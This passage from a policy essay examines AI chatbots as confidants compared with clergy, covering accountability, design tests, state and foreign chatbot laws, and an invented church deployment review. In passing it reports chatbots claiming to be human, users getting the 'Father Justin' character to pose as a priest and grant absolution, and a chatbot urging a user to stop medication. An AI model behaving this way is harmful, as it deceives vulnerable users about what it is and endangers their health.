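Defenders of the argument can grant all this and reply that a company answers to regulators for its overall rate of harm and to courts in lawsuits, while the person harmed has nobody to confront. Suppose a company cuts its rate of dangerous replies from two in a thousand conversations to one. That halves the number of people harmed, which should please a regulator. But a woman who is still harmed does not learn why the chatbot encouraged her to stop her medication. The engineers who trained it never saw her conversation, and the chatbot that apologizes to her made no decisions about how it was built.

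Nally's parents knew the names of the pastors who had counselled their son, and their lawyer could question them under oath about what they had said to him and why. This did not bring the parents peace, and after the ruling they vowed to go on "seeking justice", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling in Suicide Case Deals Bitter Blow to Grieving Family*. People who can confront an advisor may still not get a satisfying answer, and many people abused by clergy could not safely confront anyone.

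A company can answer for its AI's advice, much as a hospital answers for its equipment, even if the AI itself cannot. This weakens the argument that AI advice lacks accountability. For deaths and other grave harms, the company may be more accountable than a church, because courts can examine its records and make it pay damages, and it can correct the fault for every user.

The reply is strongest for smaller harms, which are probably far more common. Hardly anyone will sue over advice that ended a friendship or led them to quit a decent job, and no newspaper will report it. A barber who advised a customer to quit his job would see him again next month and have to ask about the job hunt. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the man could complain to it or press a button to mark the response as bad, but he would probably never know whether anyone at the company read his feedback.

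## What safe deployment would require

AI companies can provide some of what advisors embedded in a community offer, but the rest has to come from people. For example, a company could hire someone to respond to a man whose chatbot told him to quit his job. The chatbot would still lack the local knowledge that an advisor might get from a cousin at the man's firm, such as whether his department is about to close.

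### A requirement and a test for each property

AI can already match a good advisor at remembering facts and finding services. It can approximate an advisor's personal referrals and local knowledge by connecting users with people. It should not pretend to share users' suffering.

| Property | What AI can do | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Finds services well, but needs people for a handoff | Suggest a named person the user trusts before a service, and help the user make contact | Count completed contacts with a helper as well as helplines shown |
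| Discretion | Doesn't gossip, but needs trained staff to judge when someone else must know | Do not promise confidentiality, and explain early who may read the chat or receive an alert | Ask users who could see their chat, and check their answers |
| Continuity | Can store facts for decades, but cannot guarantee the relationship | Give users notice before retiring a model | Compare the date of the notice with the date of the change |
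| Local knowledge | Needs people who know the situation | Ask for the other side of a quarrel before judging it | Submit both sides separately and count how often the chatbot clears both |
| Sharing a burden | Should not imitate it | Do not claim to suffer, or to worry about the user between chats | Ask, late in a long conversation, whether the chatbot is human |
| Accountability | The company can provide some, but the chatbot should not imitate remorse | Send complaints to a named employee who has to reply | File trial complaints and count the specific answers |

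Counting how often a chatbot shows people a helpline is easy, but the count doesn't show whether they called. From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Suppose one chatbot shows a helpline to 1,000 people, 30 of whom call, and another shows it to 200 people, 60 of whom call. The first company would report five times as many referrals, although half as many of its users called.

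Companies could count how often users contact a person for help without listening to the calls. A helpline could report how many people reached it through a button in the app, and the chatbot could ask users a few days later whether they had spoken to anyone, though both methods would miss some people. A company that wanted a high count might push users toward whoever answers fastest, so it should also ask users whether the contact helped.

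The evidence for suggesting a named person first is weaker. Varadarajan and colleagues found that such suggestions were associated with people getting in touch with someone, but could not show that the suggestions caused it. Companies should treat the practice as a default to test, except when someone is in immediate danger and needs emergency help first.

Giving users six months' notice before retiring a model seems feasible, since OpenAI normally gives developers that much. A company that finds a model dangerous may have to withdraw it sooner, but it can still explain why and let users keep their chats.

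It takes a minute to test whether a chatbot will claim to be human, and some products fail. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One Character.AI character answered "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde character called itself "quite human". That answer is harmless in a game, where nobody expects Wilde to be alive, but riskier when a user has spent three months telling the character about her divorce. A chatbot should drop the role when a user sincerely asks whether it is human or confides something serious.

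### Users with nobody safe to tell

Requiring AI confidants to send users to other people works badly for users who have no one to turn to, or no one safe. The religion scholar Margarita Guillory told Barlow that religious institutions may be unable to meet some people's needs (*Should You Talk to God Using an App?*, 2026).

A chatbot that always suggests talking to a trusted local person could send a woman whose husband hits her to a pastor who has been his friend since school. The pastor might then tell him. A man who has just moved to a new city may know nobody there, and the same suggestion would remind him of that every night.

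A safer chatbot would do four things for them:

- It would ask whether there is anyone they would feel safe telling, and accept "no" as an answer.
- It would never contact anyone they had not chosen.
- It would offer help from outside their community, such as a refuge, a helpline or a counsellor in another town.
- It would keep talking to them if they turned all of this down.

The last of these may encourage dependence, but ending the conversation would not give the man a friend. The chatbot could help him find a football team or an evening class, and the company could ask him six months later whether he knew more people.

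Average results can hide harm to users who have no one safe to tell. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 90 have someone safe to tell and 10 do not. A chatbot that always says "talk to your family or your pastor" gets 20 of the 90 to do so and puts 3 of the 10 in danger. The overall result looks good, but asking first whether those people are safe to tell might keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger. Companies should therefore report results separately for users who have no one safe to tell.

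Simulated users in the test conversations should also reveal the danger late, as people often do. One might first describe her pastor as kind, then mention ten messages later that he told her husband her secret. The chatbot passes if it then stops suggesting that she talk to him.

### Three arrangements

A general-purpose chatbot that can connect users with people would reach the most users, including those with no community. OpenAI's Trusted Contact does this for adults who have someone to nominate. The company can also correct the chatbot for everyone at once. But the chatbot has no local contacts in the user's town, and it relies on other people to respond to the users it refers. If ChatGPT arranged a call for one in a thousand of its 1.2 billion weekly users, clinics and helplines would have to handle 1.2 million extra calls a week.

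A congregation or charity could run its own chatbot and have people supervise it. The chatbot could offer a visit from a named volunteer, and members who disliked its advice would know whom to complain to. The danger is that users may treat its advice as if it had the authority of the church.

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, a California organization that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an AI character called Father Justin, who wore a priest's collar. Users soon got him to claim to be a real priest, hear their confessions and offer absolution, which Catholics believe only a priest can give. Within days, Catholic Answers replaced him with a lay version called Justin. This removed the false claim to be a priest, but it did not provide anyone to follow up with people who confide in him.

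Churches can now buy such assistants ready-made, including Gloo's Ministry Chat, but people willing to supervise them may be harder to find. In Barna's surveys, 53% of practicing Christians would trust AI's advice on building meaningful relationships, compared with 8% of Protestant pastors. Sceptical pastors might check the chatbot's replies carefully or avoid it entirely.

Local supervision also reduces privacy, because a church volunteer who reads about an affair may see the couple at church on Sunday. For a woman whose pastor is her husband's friend, a chatbot that reports to the pastor is worse than one run by a distant company.

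In the third arrangement, the advisor keeps the relationship and uses AI as an assistant. A minister could use it to check whether a month without sleep sounds like depression, find a clinic with openings, and set a reminder to ask how the appointment went. Many clergy are weak at these tasks. RAND suggests a similar use in medicine, where AI could brief overworked staff on a patient's spiritual tradition.

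When a minister uses an AI assistant to help him advise a parishioner, she still has an advisor who has local knowledge and the power to act, and whom she can confront if the advice is bad. However, this does nothing for people who have no advisor or are afraid of theirs. The minister may also type a secret into a company's records without the parishioner's knowledge, and a sycophantic assistant could strengthen his prejudices about her. He should leave out names, ask permission before entering anything that could identify her, and never enter anything from confession. To test the arrangement, a church could count referrals and follow-up calls before and after ministers start using the assistant.

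Where a decent advisor already exists, AI assistance puts the least at risk. A general-purpose chatbot is more use to people without one.

### What American law requires

Two American laws serve as models for regulating companion chatbots used by adults as well as children. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar crisis rule but requires the notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

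New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship and, among other things, ask emotional questions unprompted. A general-purpose chatbot that waits for the user to speak may not be covered, even if the user confides in it a great deal. California's law covers any system that can meet social needs over repeated conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, as *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out. Californians injured by a violation can sue, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

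MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by June 2026, including California and New York, and reports that all such laws require crisis referral. From January 2027, Oregon will also require an additional response to users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing a helpline, though Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Oregon does not define this response. A Washington law that takes effect the same day will require companies to stop chatbots from encouraging minors to isolate themselves or rely on the chatbot alone for emotional support.

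California's newer statute, Adam's Law, also protects minors (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, though most of its duties start in July 2027. By default, a child's chatbot will not carry memories from one conversation to the next, and the child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a teenager who is afraid to link a parent's account keeps the limits, even if they have no one else to talk to.

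When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California's new chatbot laws require the company either to notify a linked parent or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company may not choose to notify the parent if that risks serious harm to the child. This is more flexible than the requirement to alert parents that Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, and it is the best provision in these laws for a child in a dangerous home. But a later clause, on children who have already seriously harmed themselves, requires notice to a parent where practicable and does not repeat the exception for risk of serious harm.

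Adam's Law also requires independent audits from 2029, but companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including some of the worst performers in Liao and colleagues' tests.

New York's law on chatbots for minors, signed in October 2026, takes effect on 1 January. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans chatbots from claiming a personal relationship with a minor, flattering them or encouraging secrecy. It also bans chatbots from using personal matters that the minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a girl wrote on Monday that her stepfather comes into her room at night, the chatbot could not consider that on Thursday when she asked about a weekend alone with him. California's limit on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety, and New York should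 add the same exemption.

Gluck told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that the law's broad terms make it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more generally for targeted safeguards that do not cut children off from useful tools. The girl's case supports that argument because the memory rule could block a follow-up question that a good school nurse would ask.

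The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* regulates therapy rather than companionship. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may use AI to keep records or organize referrals, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. This keeps a licensed person responsible for the treatment. Even if clinicians supervised it, a service like Therabot, which reduced depression in a trial, would probably also be barred.

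The Act exempts peer support and explicitly faith-based counselling by clergy or other religious leaders, so a minister should be free to use AI to prepare for a conversation. A church could not safely rely on the exemption if its chatbot offered to treat depression, because a chatbot is not a religious leader. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also restricted AI therapy in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

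The table shows how far these American laws secure each property.

| Property | What the laws secure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Crisis signposting | A count of people who reached help |
| Discretion | A ban in California on selling children's chat data | A warning to adults about who may read their chats |
| Continuity | Nothing, and the rules for minors limit memory | Notice before a company retires a model |
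| Local knowledge | Nothing, though bans on flattering minors may help | Asking for the other side of a quarrel |
| Sharing a burden | Honesty that the listener is not human | A route to someone who can share it |
| Accountability | Lawsuits, penalties and some audits | An answer to an ordinary complaint |

### Rules in other countries

China goes further on alerts by requiring a company that detects a user in real crisis to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, as Just Security explains. Five government bodies jointly published these rules on humanlike AI in April 2026, three months before they took effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites the scholar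 Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger's sudden arrival in a seemingly private chat could make matters worse. Calling a guardian could also make matters worse if the user is hiding from that guardian.

Europe and Australia are focusing on children's dependence on chatbots. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would stop chatbots open to minors from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for a harm that may take a long time to appear. Australia's lower house has passed an amendment with a similar aim, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

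### A deployment review

In this invented case, three churches in Fresno, California, want to offer adults a chatbot from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. They would build it on a commercial model and have eight trained volunteers take turns on call. Before a trial in March 2027, they ask a nurse who belongs to none of the churches to review the plan.

The churches want to call the chatbot Pastor Dan. The nurse, who has read about Father Justin, calls it Night Desk instead. Users first see a message explaining that it is software, that volunteers read the conversations it flags, and that secrecy is not guaranteed.

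She then checks the law. Night Desk can sustain a relationship over many nights, so SB 243 probably applies, and it has no exemption for churches. The churches must publish a crisis protocol and, from July, report their referrals. Adam's Law requires them either to check users' ages or to give everyone the protections for children. They choose to admit only adults. Under the state's draft rules, a website cannot rely on users to declare their own age, so the nurse picks a service that confirms someone is an adult without passing on a name. She also publishes the volunteers' phone number for people who don't want their age checked.

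Her first tests use 40 quarrels, each told once from each side. Night Desk clears both people in 14 of them. After the churches tell it to ask about the other person before giving an opinion, the number falls to 5.

In the next 60 conversations, the person closest to the user is dangerous. In 9 of them, Night Desk suggests the user's own pastor because the churches' instructions list the pastors first. The churches change the instructions so that Night Desk asks whom the user would feel safe telling and offers a refuge or a volunteer from another congregation.

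The nurse runs 300 more conversations, because a chatbot that failed 3% of the time would still have a 16% chance of passing another 60 (0.97^60). If it failed 1% of the time, its chance of passing all 300 would be about 5% (0.99^300). Night Desk passes all 300, as well as another 300 long conversations about suicide.

During a three-month trial, Night Desk suggests help to 240 people. It shows a randomly chosen half of them a phone number and offers the other half a call from the volunteer on duty, who helps them contact a clinic, a helpline or someone they trust. Two weeks later the nurse asks whether they have spoken to any of these. She doesn't count the volunteer's call, and counts people who don't reply as having reached nobody.

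Eighteen of the 120 people who saw a phone number reached someone (15%), compared with 36 of the 120 who were offered a call (30%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 25 percentage points. The true gap may be smaller, because people who had already spoken to a volunteer may have been more willing to answer the nurse. One woman hung up when she recognized the volunteer's voice from church, so users can now choose a volunteer from another congregation.

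The nurse approves Night Desk on these conditions:

- It runs only when a volunteer is on call.
- The churches pause it if it sends anyone to a person they have described as unsafe.
- They repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes.
- They give users three months' notice before closing it.
- Complaints go to her, and she replies within a week.

The pastors ask for a weekly summary of what people are confiding, without names, so that they can pray for them. She declines because, in congregations this small, the pastors would soon guess who had written about the affair and who had written about the drinking. She agrees instead to send them a monthly count of how many people reached help.
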